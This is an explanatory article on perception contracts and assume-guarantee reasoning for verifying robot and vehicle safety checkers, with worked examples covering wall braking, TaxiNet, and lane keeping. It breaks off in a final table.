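# Perception contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning for robot safety checkers

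## Why does a robot safety checker's guarantee depend on perception?

A safety checker is software that tests what a robot is about to do. Another program proposes an action or a whole plan. The checker compares the proposal with explicit rules, or with a model of how the robot moves, and admits or blocks it. Explicit rules let engineers prove, for example, that a robot which carries out only admitted actions will never hit a wall.

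That proof is about the actual positions of the robot and the wall, but the checker works from an estimate of them. The robot's perception module (its sensors and the software that interprets them, usually including a neural network) computes this estimate from camera images or other readings. If the estimate is wrong, the robot can hit the wall even when the checker applies its rules correctly. Research on this problem uses assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard way to verify a complex system part by part, in which each part's guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the other parts hold. A perception contract applies this idea to perception by specifying how wrong the estimate can be before the safety proof fails.

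Many machines already depend on vision in this way. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) lists autonomous driving, robotic surgery and aircraft control. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Robots that get their plans from a language model also need a checker, because nobody has verified the program that writes the plans.

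### From scene to motion

A robot of this kind runs in a loop. The sensors record the scene, the perception module turns the recording into an estimate, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the robot moves, which changes what the sensors record next. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write one turn of the loop as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

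In the formula, x(t) is the true state at time t: the robot's actual position and speed, and whatever in its surroundings matters for safety. The perception module h produces the state estimate h(x(t), e), where e represents environment conditions, such as fog or low sun, that affect the estimate but are not part of the state. The controller g turns the estimate into a command, such as an amount of braking. The dynamics f then give the next true state, x(t+1), from the current state and the command.

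*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies, for example, a lane-keeping car whose true state is its position on the road and its heading. A neural network called LaneNet picks out the pixels that belong to lane markings, and further software fits curves to them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane. Here g is a short steering formula. The environment conditions include the daylight, the road surface and the type of lane marking.

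The true state x(t) appears twice in the formula. The physics depends on it directly, but the controller receives only the estimate produced by h. A safety checker is part of g, so it must also rely on that estimate.

Engineers know f and g fairly well, since f is a set of equations of motion and g is code. They have no comparable description of h, because nobody can write down how wet asphalt at dawn alters a camera image. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to try to prove anything about h, so they sample it instead.

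### Invariants and reachable sets

To prove a robot safe, engineers first define the unsafe states. For the lane-keeping car, these are the states in which it is more than half a lane's width from the centre line. The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from given starting states. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe.

A safety checker needs an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Checking only whether the robot is safe now is not enough, because a robot that is 10 cm from a wall and moving at 1.5 m/s has not hit anything yet, but ordinary brakes can no longer stop it in time. Miao and colleagues define the version that controllers use, called a control invariant set. A set R is control invariant if every state x in R is safe and has some command u for which the next state f(x, u) is also in R. Safety then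 follows by induction, since the robot starts in R and each such command keeps it there.

The checker admits commands that keep the robot inside the invariant and replaces those that do not. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, calls such software a safety filter and notes that it works independently of whatever controller proposes the commands. This independence makes a filter attractive for robots with learned controllers.

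All of this mathematics depends on x, which the checker does not have. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming perfect perception. Miao and colleagues explicitly assume that there is a perfect observer h*, which returns the correct value for every state, and a controller that keeps the system inside R when h* supplies its input. There are decent reasons to make this assumption. Control theorists have long designed the estimator and the controller separately, because under suitable conditions doing so does not reduce performance. Conventional sensors also tend to have well-understood limits, so engineers can allow for their errors afterwards.

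Neural networks do not come with an error specification. In Miao and colleagues' simulations of rain and fog, an object detector sometimes failed to find a vehicle ahead. Dean, Taylor and colleagues had already warned in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) that the guarantees of modern control theory often rely on accurate estimates and weaken as measurement error grows. How much they weaken depends on the kind of error, as a small example shows.

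### A robot, a wall and 0.3 m

Take a robot that drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and reconsiders its action every 0.2 s. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a stopping rule for such robots with the help of a theorem prover. To brake from speed v at rate b, a robot needs a distance of v²/2b, which here is 2.25/4 = 0.5625 m. In the 0.2 s before it can react, it covers another 0.30 m. The total is 0.8625 m, or about 0.86 m. So the checker lets the robot drive on only if the wall is farther away than that, and otherwise makes it brake. (The full rule also allows for a robot that speeds up during the reaction time.)

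The invariant is that the distance to the wall exceeds v²/2b. Suppose it holds now. If the checker lets the robot drive on, the wall was more than 0.8625 m away, the robot travels 0.30 m, and more than 0.5625 m remains, which is enough to brake. If the checker makes the robot brake, the distance and v²/2b shrink by the same amount. Either way, the invariant holds at the next check, so the robot never touches the wall.

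Now suppose the perception module places the wall 0.3 m too far away. When the wall is 0.60 m away, the estimate is 0.90 m. This is more than 0.8625 m, so the checker allows another 0.2 s of driving. At the next check, the wall is 0.30 m away. The checker now orders full braking, but the robot still hits the wall at about 1 m/s, even though the proof and the checker's code are both correct.

Adding a margin to the required distance fixes this. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.3 m, the checker can demand an estimated distance of more than 1.1625 m. The true distance is then more than 0.8625 m, so the old proof still applies. Mitsch and colleagues proved a general version: if the robot's measured position differs from its true position by no more than some bound, adding that bound to the required distance ensures that the robot still stops before any collision. The margin reduces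 the space the robot can use, because even when its estimates are exact, it starts braking up to 0.3 m earlier than it has to.

None of this helps if the perception module does not detect the wall. The rule compares the required distance with the estimated distance to each known obstacle, and an undetected wall has no estimated distance to add a margin to. The table shows what happens in each case when the wall is actually 0.60 m away.

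| Estimated distance | Required distance | Checker's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m (exact) | 0.86 m | Brake | Stops about 4 cm short |
| 0.90 m | 0.86 m | Drive on | Hits the wall at about 1 m/s |
| 0.90 m | 1.16 m (with margin) | Brake | Stops about 4 cm short |
| None (wall never detected) | Any | Drive on | Hits the wall at 1.5 m/s |

### Bounded errors and missed objects

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written for Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) considered how often the last row happens in practice compared with the second. They proposed a driving policy that provably never causes an accident unless there is a sensing mistake. A sensing system can miss an object, report one that is not there, measure a real object wrongly, or misread its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. They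 expected the dangerous cases to come mostly from missed objects, because a comfortable ride keeps the car well clear of the minimum safe distance, so ordinary measurement errors rarely matter.

That expectation had no data behind it. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) provides some measurements. Taiwo and Ekechi placed simulated stationary robots in public video of pedestrians and counted how often a stop rule allowed a robot to proceed while a person was within half a metre. With their most accurate way of locating people, the rule missed 56.7 percent of the dangerous moments in one scene and 77.5 percent in another. People for whom the system had no position, mostly because the detector had not found them, accounted for 33.0 and 64.2 of those percentage points, respectively.

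Adding a margin of twice the estimated position uncertainty reduced the misses to 37.9 and 65.2 percent, almost down to the share caused by people without an estimated position. Most of the danger remained, and reducing it much further would take a better detector, because a wider margin could remove almost none of it. A better detector would also change the split between misses caused by missing positions and those caused by position errors. The raw rates are not typical of robots, since the cameras looked down from above and the detector had no special training for that view. Margins can also cause many more unnecessary stops. With a cruder way of locating people, whose error was around a metre, adding the same margin multiplied unnecessary stops by about 20 in the first scene and 13 in the second.

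Even small bounded errors can be harmful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. A position error of 5 m is under 3.5 percent of the distance, but it can be the difference between a vehicle in the car's own lane, which requires immediate hard braking, and one parked at the roadside, which does not. A useful limit on perception error must therefore be stated in terms of what the checker's rule depends on, which here is the lane.

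Missed objects allow a different kind of limit, on how long the perception module may keep missing them. Suppose the module misses the wall in the example at eight checks in a row, starting when the wall is 3 m away. By the next check, the robot has covered 2.4 m and the wall is 0.60 m away. The robot can still stop if the module detects the wall at that check, but not if the module misses it again. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a similar count for a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

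The guarantee also depends on how far the robot can sense. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) requires a margin of roughly the braking distance, so that new sensor data cannot reveal an obstacle that is already too close to avoid. Even with this margin, a robot may be able to avoid either of two new obstacles alone but have no way past both. Mitsch and colleagues handle a limited field of view by ensuring that the robot can stop within the area it can observe, but they offer no guarantee about obstacles that come from outside that area.

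### A conditional guarantee

The designers of a checker can therefore promise that the robot is safe if perception stays within stated limits. For the robot and the wall, the limits would be that the distance error is at most 0.3 m and that every wall is detected in time to brake. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, where a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the speed limit. The driver has to know the speedometer's maximum error, and a neural network does not come with a stated maximum error.

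Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that if a model of a system has a property, and the assumptions linking the model to the real machine hold, then the real machine has that property too. Without the second condition, the proof applies only to the model. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Safety was the most common guarantee, but assumptions about sensing and perception made up only 8.5 percent of the assumption labels, compared with 53.8 percent for assumptions about modelling. They acknowledge that some perception assumptions may be hidden inside the broader models, but they also found that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it as a condition.

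## How does assume-guarantee reasoning split the proof?

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the safety proof into two claims because nobody can describe the perception module exactly. The first claim is that the controller and the robot's motion are safe as long as perception meets some assumption, and the second is that perception meets that assumption.

### The basic rule

The usual notation for such a claim is ⟨A, M, P⟩, where M is a component, P is a property such as "the robot never hits the wall", and A is an assumption about whatever M is connected to. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, define the triple as true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. When A is simply "true", a condition that always holds, M must ensure P in any surroundings. The simplest rule for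 combining triples is:

if ⟨A, M1, P⟩ and ⟨true, M2, A⟩, then ⟨true, M1 ‖ M2, P⟩

The sign ‖ means the two components run together. For a robot, M1 is the controller and the dynamics, and M2 is the sensor and the perception software.

A simplified version of the robot and wall illustrates the rule. The robot moves along a corridor of cells and is 3, 2 or 1 cells from the wall. A distance of 0 is a collision. At each step, the perception module reports a distance of 1, 2 or 3. The controller moves the robot one cell forward if the reported distance is 2 or more and keeps it still if it is 1. The property P is that the true distance never reaches 0.

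M1 alone does not satisfy P, because a report of 3 when the robot is 1 cell away sends it into the wall. So let A be "when the true distance is 1, the report is 1". Proving ⟨A, M1, P⟩ takes three checks, none of which involves an image or a network. From distance 3, the robot moves to 2 or stays, whatever the report. From 2, it moves to 1 or stays. From 1, the report must be 1, so it stays.

The remaining premise, ⟨true, M2, A⟩, is about perception alone. A requires a correct distance only in the last cell, so a module can satisfy it while reporting random distances everywhere before that. A module that is right 99 percent of the time still violates A if its few mistakes occur in the last cell.

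### From programs to suppliers

The triple descends from Floyd-Hoare logic, which describes a piece of a program by a condition that holds before it runs and another that holds afterwards. This works well for programs that run one at a time, but programs that run side by side can disturb each other partway through. In the late 1970s, Nissim Francez and Amir Pnueli proposed describing each program by what it assumes of its environment and what it guarantees in return. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) built a proof method on such pairs for processes that communicate only by messages. Cliff Jones did the same for programs with shared variables in 1983, and Pnueli later carried the idea into temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Components that depend on each other in a loop need extra care. As Abadi and Lamport point out in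 *Conjoining Specifications*, a plain "assumption implies guarantee" lets a system break its guarantee first if its environment breaks the assumption later.

The word "contract" came from software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer popularised "design by contract". In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) set out a general theory for whole systems, with car and aircraft makers in mind. These companies assemble parts from many suppliers, who may never write down their assumptions, and the mismatches then surface during integration. In industry figures from 2008 that Benveniste and colleagues reproduce, integration and testing was the design phase most often delayed in the car industry, at 63 percent.

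A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component implements the contract if it delivers G whenever A holds, and when A fails it owes nothing. Engineers also need to know when they can swap one component for another without redoing the proof. The answer is refinement, which Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, define as follows. Treat A and G as sets of possible behaviours, and count every behaviour that breaks A as part of G, since the component owes nothing there. Then contract 1 refines contract 2 if

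A1 ⊇ A2 and G1 ⊆ G2

A replacement module may assume less and guarantee more than the original. Suppose a robot's perception module guarantees a distance error of at most 0.3 m in daylight. A new module that guarantees at most 0.2 m in daylight and at dusk refines the old contract, so every proof that relied on the old contract still holds. A module that guarantees at most 0.1 m, but only while the robot turns slowly, does not refine it, because the existing controller may turn fast.

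### Computing the weakest assumption

Guessing A is harder for a realistic controller than it was for the corridor, and a bad guess can be too strict. Assuming that every report is exact would also make the first claim true, but it would exclude many modules that are good enough. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute the weakest assumption, which every safe perception module satisfies.

They model M1 as a finite set of states connected by labelled arrows. Two kinds of event pass between M1 and perception, the true states that the dynamics produce and the estimates that perception returns. They first check M1 with perfect perception to isolate any faults in the controller. Then they remove perception and let the estimate take any value at every step. The algorithm has five steps.

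1. Add an error state that the model enters whenever P fails, and hide every event that does not cross the interface.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the model can get there from some state without needing another estimate, perception can no longer prevent the failure, so treat that state as an error too.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error, because a sequence is acceptable only if it guarantees safety.
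4. Allow every sequence that M1 can never produce, since it cannot do any harm.
5. Delete the error state and all arrows into it.

The resulting assumption accepts the sequences of true states and estimates that keep the system safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a perception module satisfies this assumption if and only if the system containing it satisfies P. For the corridor, the procedure produces the same A as above.

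### TaxiNet

The method was tested on TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network in an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. Two safety properties, supplied by an industrial partner, require the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

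To get a finite model, Păsăreanu and colleagues cut the taxiway lengthwise into three strips, with boundaries 2.7 m on either side of the line. They divided the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. This gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. The controller has only three commands (left, straight and right), so several estimates produce the same command and many errors are harmless. The table shows how much error the assumption allows in three of the states.

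| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre strip, heading straight | Any | All 9 |
| Right strip, heading straight | Left or straight | 6 of 9 |
| Right strip, heading right | Left | 3 of 9 |

In the last row, the network may report the exact state, the right strip with a straight heading, or the centre strip with a heading to the right. An ordinary accuracy test would mark two of these three answers wrong, but all of them make the controller turn left. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rules are similar to perception contracts, which also relate true states to estimates.

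These rules refer to the true state, so they are useful for training and testing, where engineers know it. A flying or taxiing aircraft has only its estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that refers only to estimates, so that it can be used as an onboard monitor. It has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and dynamics. With 101 strips instead of three, the network has 303 possible outputs, and the assumption grows to 301 states. Computing it took 82 seconds on a laptop.

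The monitor can check estimates without access to the true position because the model aircraft starts from a known position and each command moves it in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the position, so the monitor can track the position from the estimates alone, using one state for each of the seven positions that the model aircraft can safely reach. The guarantee therefore depends on the real aircraft moving just as the model does, and the model has no crosswind.

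The assumption is computed without using the network or any images, so it applies in all weather and stays the same if engineers retrain TaxiNet, replace it or mount a different camera. It must be recomputed only if the controller, the dynamics or the safety property changes.

The rule's weakness is that the network may not meet the assumption A. Păsăreanu and colleagues regard a formal proof of ⟨true, M2, A⟩ as infeasible, which leaves one of the rule's two premises unproved. Their measurements on 11,108 images suggest that this premise is false for TaxiNet. When the aircraft was in the left strip, one version of the network placed it in the centre strip 68 percent of the time. When the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right, the measured rates imply an unacceptable estimate about a quarter of the time, assuming, as their model does, that errors in position and heading are independent.

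The monitor still keeps the model aircraft safe, because it aborts at the first unacceptable estimate. But the probability of an abort approaches 1 the longer the aircraft taxis, though more slowly with the more accurate of the two networks tested. After an abort, an aircraft on a taxiway can at least stop and wait. Other researchers accept probabilistic guarantees instead of certain ones. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and network with measured probabilities, and *ScenicProver* (2025) gives each contract a probability that a run satisfies it.

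### Which component broke its contract?

Contracts also help locate the fault after a failure. In *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025) give each component's contract one of three verdicts: active if the assumption and the guarantee both held, failed if the assumption held but the guarantee did not, and idle if the assumption did not hold. Only a failed contract points to a fault in that component. If the contract is idle, the investigator next checks whichever component should have kept the assumption true.

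In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta tested the idea with handwritten contracts for InterFuser, an off-the-shelf driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The car kept to the middle lane of a three-lane highway while two other cars moved around it. Perception had to place each car in the correct lane, with a position error of at most 2 m. Control had to brake whenever the estimates showed a car ahead within the braking distance plus 1 m. The other cars had to avoid cutting in dangerously. A model checker confirmed that these contracts together rule out a crash with a car in front.

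In 288 simulated runs, InterFuser's car crashed 62 times. Goyal and colleagues examined the unbroken period of danger leading up to each crash. Perception and control both violated their contracts in 51 of these periods, perception alone in 7, and control alone in 1. Neither violated its contract in the remaining 3, where the test was at fault. Another car had run into InterFuser's car while changing lanes and dragged it along, and the crash detector counted this as a frontal collision.

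Blaming perception alone would therefore have missed most of the control faults. To locate these faults, Goyal and colleagues split control into a planner, which calculates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision step, which applies the brakes. Of the 52 control failures, 49 involved the planner and 44 the decision step. In those 44, the car did not brake even though the planner's distance indicated danger. The contracts also revealed faults that happened to do no damage. Perception broke its contract in 169 of the 288 runs, far more than ended in a crash.

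A broken contract did not necessarily cause the crash. By Goyal and colleagues' measure, braking during the stretch of danger could have prevented only 1 of the 62 crashes, though the measure may undercount because it treats the car ahead as stationary. In up to 146 runs, other cars had broken the rule against dangerous behaviour, mostly by cutting in. The crash analysis leaves out all of these breaches because each stretch begins only once the car is already in danger. The method gives engineers a sound list of faults to repair, but they can't tell from it how many crashes the repairs would prevent.

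The study also shows that contracts depend on what the data mean. The proof represented each car as a point, but the simulator represented it as a box, whose centre can be in the next lane while a corner sticks out in front of the robot car. Goyal and colleagues had to redefine "ahead" and "distance" before they could check the contracts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns more generally that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components don't preserve the meanings the contracts depend on.

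Verdicts also depend on how a contract is worded. Graebener and colleagues analyse a simplified fault loosely based on Alice, Caltech's entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge for driverless cars. Alice brakes for cars waiting at an intersection. The braking tilts its laser sensors towards the ground, so it briefly stops detecting the other cars. Once it has stopped, it detects them again, treats them as new arrivals and drives into the intersection.

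Graebener and colleagues followed the contracts back from the broken guarantee and had to check only 50 of 656 component-level statements to trace the failure to perception. The perception contract guaranteed that every car would be detected as long as visibility was good, and perception had not met that guarantee. If the contract had also assumed level sensors, it would not have applied in this case, and suspicion would have moved to the braking. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that a failed contract can mean either a faulty component or a poor description of the conditions in which it works.

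### What the controller owes to perception

Alice's braking spoiled its own perception, and the basic rule does not allow for this because it requires M2 to satisfy A in any surroundings. Real perception modules usually depend on how the controller behaves. In a simulation by Damera and colleagues, a warehouse robot has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Its perception module guarantees reports that are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the distance to the worker by at most 0.30 m. This guarantee assumes that the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second (about 46 degrees per second) while a person is in view, because faster turns misalign the camera image and the laser scan. An engineer who asks for a controller that reaches the dock and avoids the worker may well forget to specify the turning limit.

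Damera and colleagues calculate the missing requirement with an operation called the quotient. It takes the contract for the whole system and the contracts of all components but one, and returns the weakest contract for the remaining component that still makes the system contract hold. The quotient thus extends the idea of the weakest assumption to any component. The resulting contract includes the mission and everything the other components assume.

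Damera and colleagues compared 384 controller designs. Twelve met the requirement they derived from the quotient, and all 12 were safe even when the other components performed only as well as their contracts required. When tested with perfect perception, 112 designs met a requirement that stated only the mission, but 88 of these were unsafe when the other components only just met their contracts. One of the unsafe designs completed 30 standard simulated runs without an incident. It then came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 m, in a setting the researchers had searched for, with the other components near their limits.

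Another controller broke an assumption of the localisation software, which estimates the robot's position, by spinning the robot too fast before docking. In all nine runs, the robot reported that it had docked when it was still 0.26 m away.

The derived requirement is strict because it refers only to signals that the controller can observe and adds a margin for everything else. In an earlier set of tests on 288 simpler designs, 24 were safe but 12 met the requirement. When Damera and colleagues allowed perception's reports to be up to 0.80 s old, 12 designs were still safe but none met the requirement.

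The calculation also works in reverse: with the controller fixed, the quotient gives the requirement for perception, which here was the same 0.40 s and 0.30 m. A language model wrote part of the perception software to meet that requirement. The first live run exposed a dropped laser scan that the tests had not covered. After a revision, the robot met its safety requirement in all 30 runs. By Damera and colleagues' formula, 30 runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.5 percent.

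## What is a perception contract?

A perception contract is a rule M that gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of estimates that perception may return without breaking the safety proof. For example, the checker for the robot driving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s orders braking whenever the estimated distance is 0.8625 m or less. If the true distance is greater than 0.8625 m, the robot is safe for the next 0.2 s whether it brakes or drives on, so M(x) contains every possible estimate. If the wall is closer, the robot must brake, so M(x) contains only estimates of up to 0.8625 m. Perception may therefore report a wall 3 m away as 5 m away, or miss it, but it may not report a wall 0.60 m away as 0.90 m away.

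*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "perception contract". A year earlier, Hsieh and colleagues had built similar maps for their lane-keeping car and called them "approximate abstractions of perception".

### Conformance and correctness

A map M has to meet two conditions to count as a contract. Miao and colleagues state them for an invariant R and a set E of environment conditions:

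- Conformance: for every x in R and every e in E, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x in R and every y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

Conformance means that the real perception module returns only estimates that M permits. Correctness means that, under the robot's dynamics, the controller keeps the robot in the invariant whichever permitted estimate it receives. These are the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule, whose assumption is that the estimate lies in M(x). Engineers can prove correctness but usually have to test conformance on samples.

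Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. If M(x) contains every estimate, any module conforms, but the controller must then be safe whatever estimate it receives. If M(x) contains only the exact value, correctness follows from the proof for perfect perception, but no real network conforms.

For a given invariant, the largest map that satisfies correctness is

M_max(x) = { y : f(x, g(y)) is in R }

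The smallest map the module conforms to contains, for each state x, only the estimates the module returns under the conditions in E. A contract exists exactly when this map fits inside M_max in every state of R. If it does not fit, engineers have to improve the perception module, cover fewer environment conditions, redesign the controller or choose a different invariant.

M_max would make the most permissive contract, but Astorga and colleagues point out that it can be too complicated to write as a simple logical formula, so they look for simpler sets inside it. They also doubt that people could write a useful contract by hand, because nobody can foresee which errors a network will make in each part of the state space. They therefore use an algorithm that learns contracts from labelled images.

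M_max resembles the weakest assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed for TaxiNet, but it can be stricter. Their assumption covers whole sequences of estimates, whereas a contract applies to each estimate separately and allows it only if the next state stays inside one chosen invariant. A contract can therefore exclude a harmless estimate only because the invariant is too narrow.

### The safety theorem

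The main theorem of Astorga and colleagues is that conformance and correctness together make the real system safe. If M satisfies both and the robot starts in R, then the robot stays in R, where every state is safe, as long as the environment conditions stay within E.

The proof is by induction on time. The robot is in R at time 0. Suppose it is in R at time t. By conformance, the estimate y = h(x(t), e) lies in M(x(t)). By correctness, acting on y leads to a state x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(y)) that is also in R. The robot is therefore in R at all times.

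This proof allows e to change from one step to the next. For example, fog can come and go, provided that E includes both fog and clear air. However, the proof assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state and conditions. Many perception modules combine several camera frames, so their estimates also depend on data stored from earlier frames. Engineers would have to include that stored data in x. Astorga and colleagues leave contracts for sequences of frames to future work.

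Their version of the theorem has one more condition, because f is only a model. The model has to "simulate" the real world, which means that for every move the real car can make, the model contains a matching move. The model doesn't have to be detailed. For example, it might let the car skid by up to a certain amount at any time, without representing how wet the road is. If the real car can skid farther than that, the theorem does not apply, however good the perception is.

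### Why the argument is not circular

The argument can look circular. The proof aims to show that the robot never goes anywhere dangerous, but it requires perception to conform to the contract wherever the robot goes, and where the robot goes depends on perception.

Induction removes the circularity because it uses conformance at time t only to draw a conclusion about time t+1, without assuming that the robot will be safe later. It also takes R as given. Engineers find R by analysing the controller with perfect perception, before they consider the network.

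Conformance has to hold throughout R, including states the robot rarely visits. Suppose engineers test a lane-keeping car's perception only on images from ordinary driving, when the car is close to the centre of its lane. If a gust of wind pushes the car half a metre sideways, it may still be inside R, but the tests don't show whether the next estimate will conform.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li and colleagues use a version without a fixed invariant. They require the contract to conform on a set that contains every state the real system can reach. They acknowledge that this seems to presuppose the answer, so they start with a very crude set. For example, a car travelling at 2.8 m/s can move sideways by at most 0.14 m in 0.05 s, whatever its perception module reports. If it starts within 1.2 m of the centre line, it is within 2.6 m half a second later. Engineers can build a contract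 that conforms everywhere within 2.6 m, substitute it for the perception module, and compute the reachable set again. The new set may be much smaller, and may even exclude every state outside the lane, although the crude set included some.

### The true state is in the contract but not in the image

A perception contract refers to the true state x, which the perception module never receives. Astorga and colleagues liken x to a ghost variable, a variable that programmers add to a proof about a program but that the running program does not use.

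A perception contract makes it possible to write a specification for perception without defining what the image looks like. A lane detector, for example, should estimate the distance between the car and the centre of the lane, and the contract limits how far that estimate may be from the true distance in each state. The detector's task is easy to state in these terms, whereas nobody can define a lane marking by the colours of its pixels.

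It also limits how engineers can use a contract. As Mitra and colleagues point out, a perception contract does not relate a network's inputs to its outputs, so the usual software for verifying neural networks cannot check it. And as with the TaxiNet rules, engineers can test it only where they know the true state, as in a simulator or on a track with accurate position sensors. (Miao and colleagues get around this by running the contract backwards, from an estimate to the true states that could have produced it.)

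### A lane-keeping car

The main example of Astorga and colleagues is a simulated electric vehicle that uses LaneNet to stay in a lane 4 m wide. Let d be the car's distance from the centre line in metres and ψ the angle between the lane and the car's heading in radians. From estimates of both, written here with the subscript "est", the controller computes the steering angle

δ = ψ_est + arctan(0.45 d_est / 2.8)

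Here 0.45 is the controller's gain and 2.8 is the speed in m/s. The front wheels can turn at most 0.61 rad (about 35 degrees) in either direction.

The safety proof uses V = √(d² + ψ²) to measure how far the car is from driving perfectly along the centre line. Here d is the car's distance from the line in metres and ψ is its angle to the line in radians, so one radian counts as much as one metre. The strict form of the invariant requires that V never increases from one step to the next, which is the same as requiring every set of states V ≤ c to be an invariant. The car starts at most 1.2 m from the centre line and at an angle of at most 15 degrees to it, so V starts at 1.23 or less. If V never increases, the car stays within 1.23 m of the centre line, and the edge of the lane is 2 m from it.

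How much perception error does this invariant tolerate? Take a car that is exactly aligned with the lane, at a distance d to one side of the centre line, and let a positive δ steer it back towards the line. Each step lasts 0.05 s, so the car travels 0.14 m. The wheelbase, which is the distance between the axles, is 1.75 m, and 0.14/1.75 = 0.08. The model of the car's motion then gives

d′ = d − 0.14 sin δ

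ψ′ = −0.08 sin δ

where d′ and ψ′ are the values after the step. Squaring and adding them shows how V changes:

V′² − V² = −0.28 d sin δ + 0.026 sin² δ

This is zero or negative exactly when

0 ≤ sin δ ≤ 10.8 d

The lower limit means the car must not steer away from the centre line. The upper limit keeps it from turning towards the line so sharply that its error grows. Because the wheels have a limited turning angle, the upper limit matters only within about 5 cm of the line.

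These limits on steering imply limits on the estimates. Suppose the distance estimate is exact but the heading estimate is wrong. The error is harmful when the estimate shows the car already pointing towards the centre line, because the controller then steers less towards the line, or even away from it. At 1 m from the line, the arctan term contributes 0.16 rad of steering towards the line, so the car tolerates a heading error of about 0.16 rad (9 degrees) in that direction. At 2 cm, it tolerates about 0.003 rad, or a fifth of a degree.

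Errors in the opposite direction matter much less. If perception reports that the car points away from the line, the controller steers back harder than necessary. At 1 m, any error of this kind is acceptable, and even at 2 cm the limit is about 0.21 rad. The set of acceptable estimates is lopsided. Distance errors behave similarly. If the heading estimate is exact and the car is 1 m from the line, any distance estimate is acceptable as long as it does not put the car on the wrong side of the line.

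On the line, the condition becomes sin δ = 0, so the two estimates would have to produce a steering angle of exactly zero, which no real network can do at every step.

### Relaxing the invariant near the centre

The strict invariant allows less perception error in the middle of the lane than at the edge. Astorga and colleagues had expected the opposite, since the car is safest in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues had met the same problem with their earlier maps, which failed for cars almost centred and aligned. They explain it with a known result in control theory, that a controller receiving measurements of limited resolution cannot reduce the tracking error all the way to zero. When the car is 1 cm to the right of the line, even a very good network may place it 1 cm to the left, and the controller then steers it slightly farther to the right.

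This does not endanger the car, so the invariant can ignore it. Astorga and colleagues replace the condition V′ ≤ V with

V′ ≤ max(V, ρ)

Under this condition V may increase, but only up to a threshold ρ, which is 1.0 in the relaxed version. The sets V ≤ c now need to be invariant only for c ≥ ρ. The guarantee about the lane is unchanged, since if V starts at or below 1.23, it still never exceeds 1.23.

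Relaxing the invariant makes the contract much looser. If an aligned car is 2 cm from the line and steers as hard as it can in the wrong direction, V rises only to about 0.11 in one step. The relaxed invariant therefore permits any estimate at that distance, and at any distance up to about 0.9 m.

Hsieh and colleagues tried an even looser invariant that requires only V ≤ 1.27, so V may rise and fall freely within that set. The table shows the largest heading error in the harmful direction that each of the three versions tolerates, for an aligned car whose distance estimate is exact. All three rows use the 0.05 s step, though Hsieh and colleagues used 0.1 s.

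| Distance from the centre line | V never increases | V may increase up to 1.0 | V stays at or below 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Any | Any |
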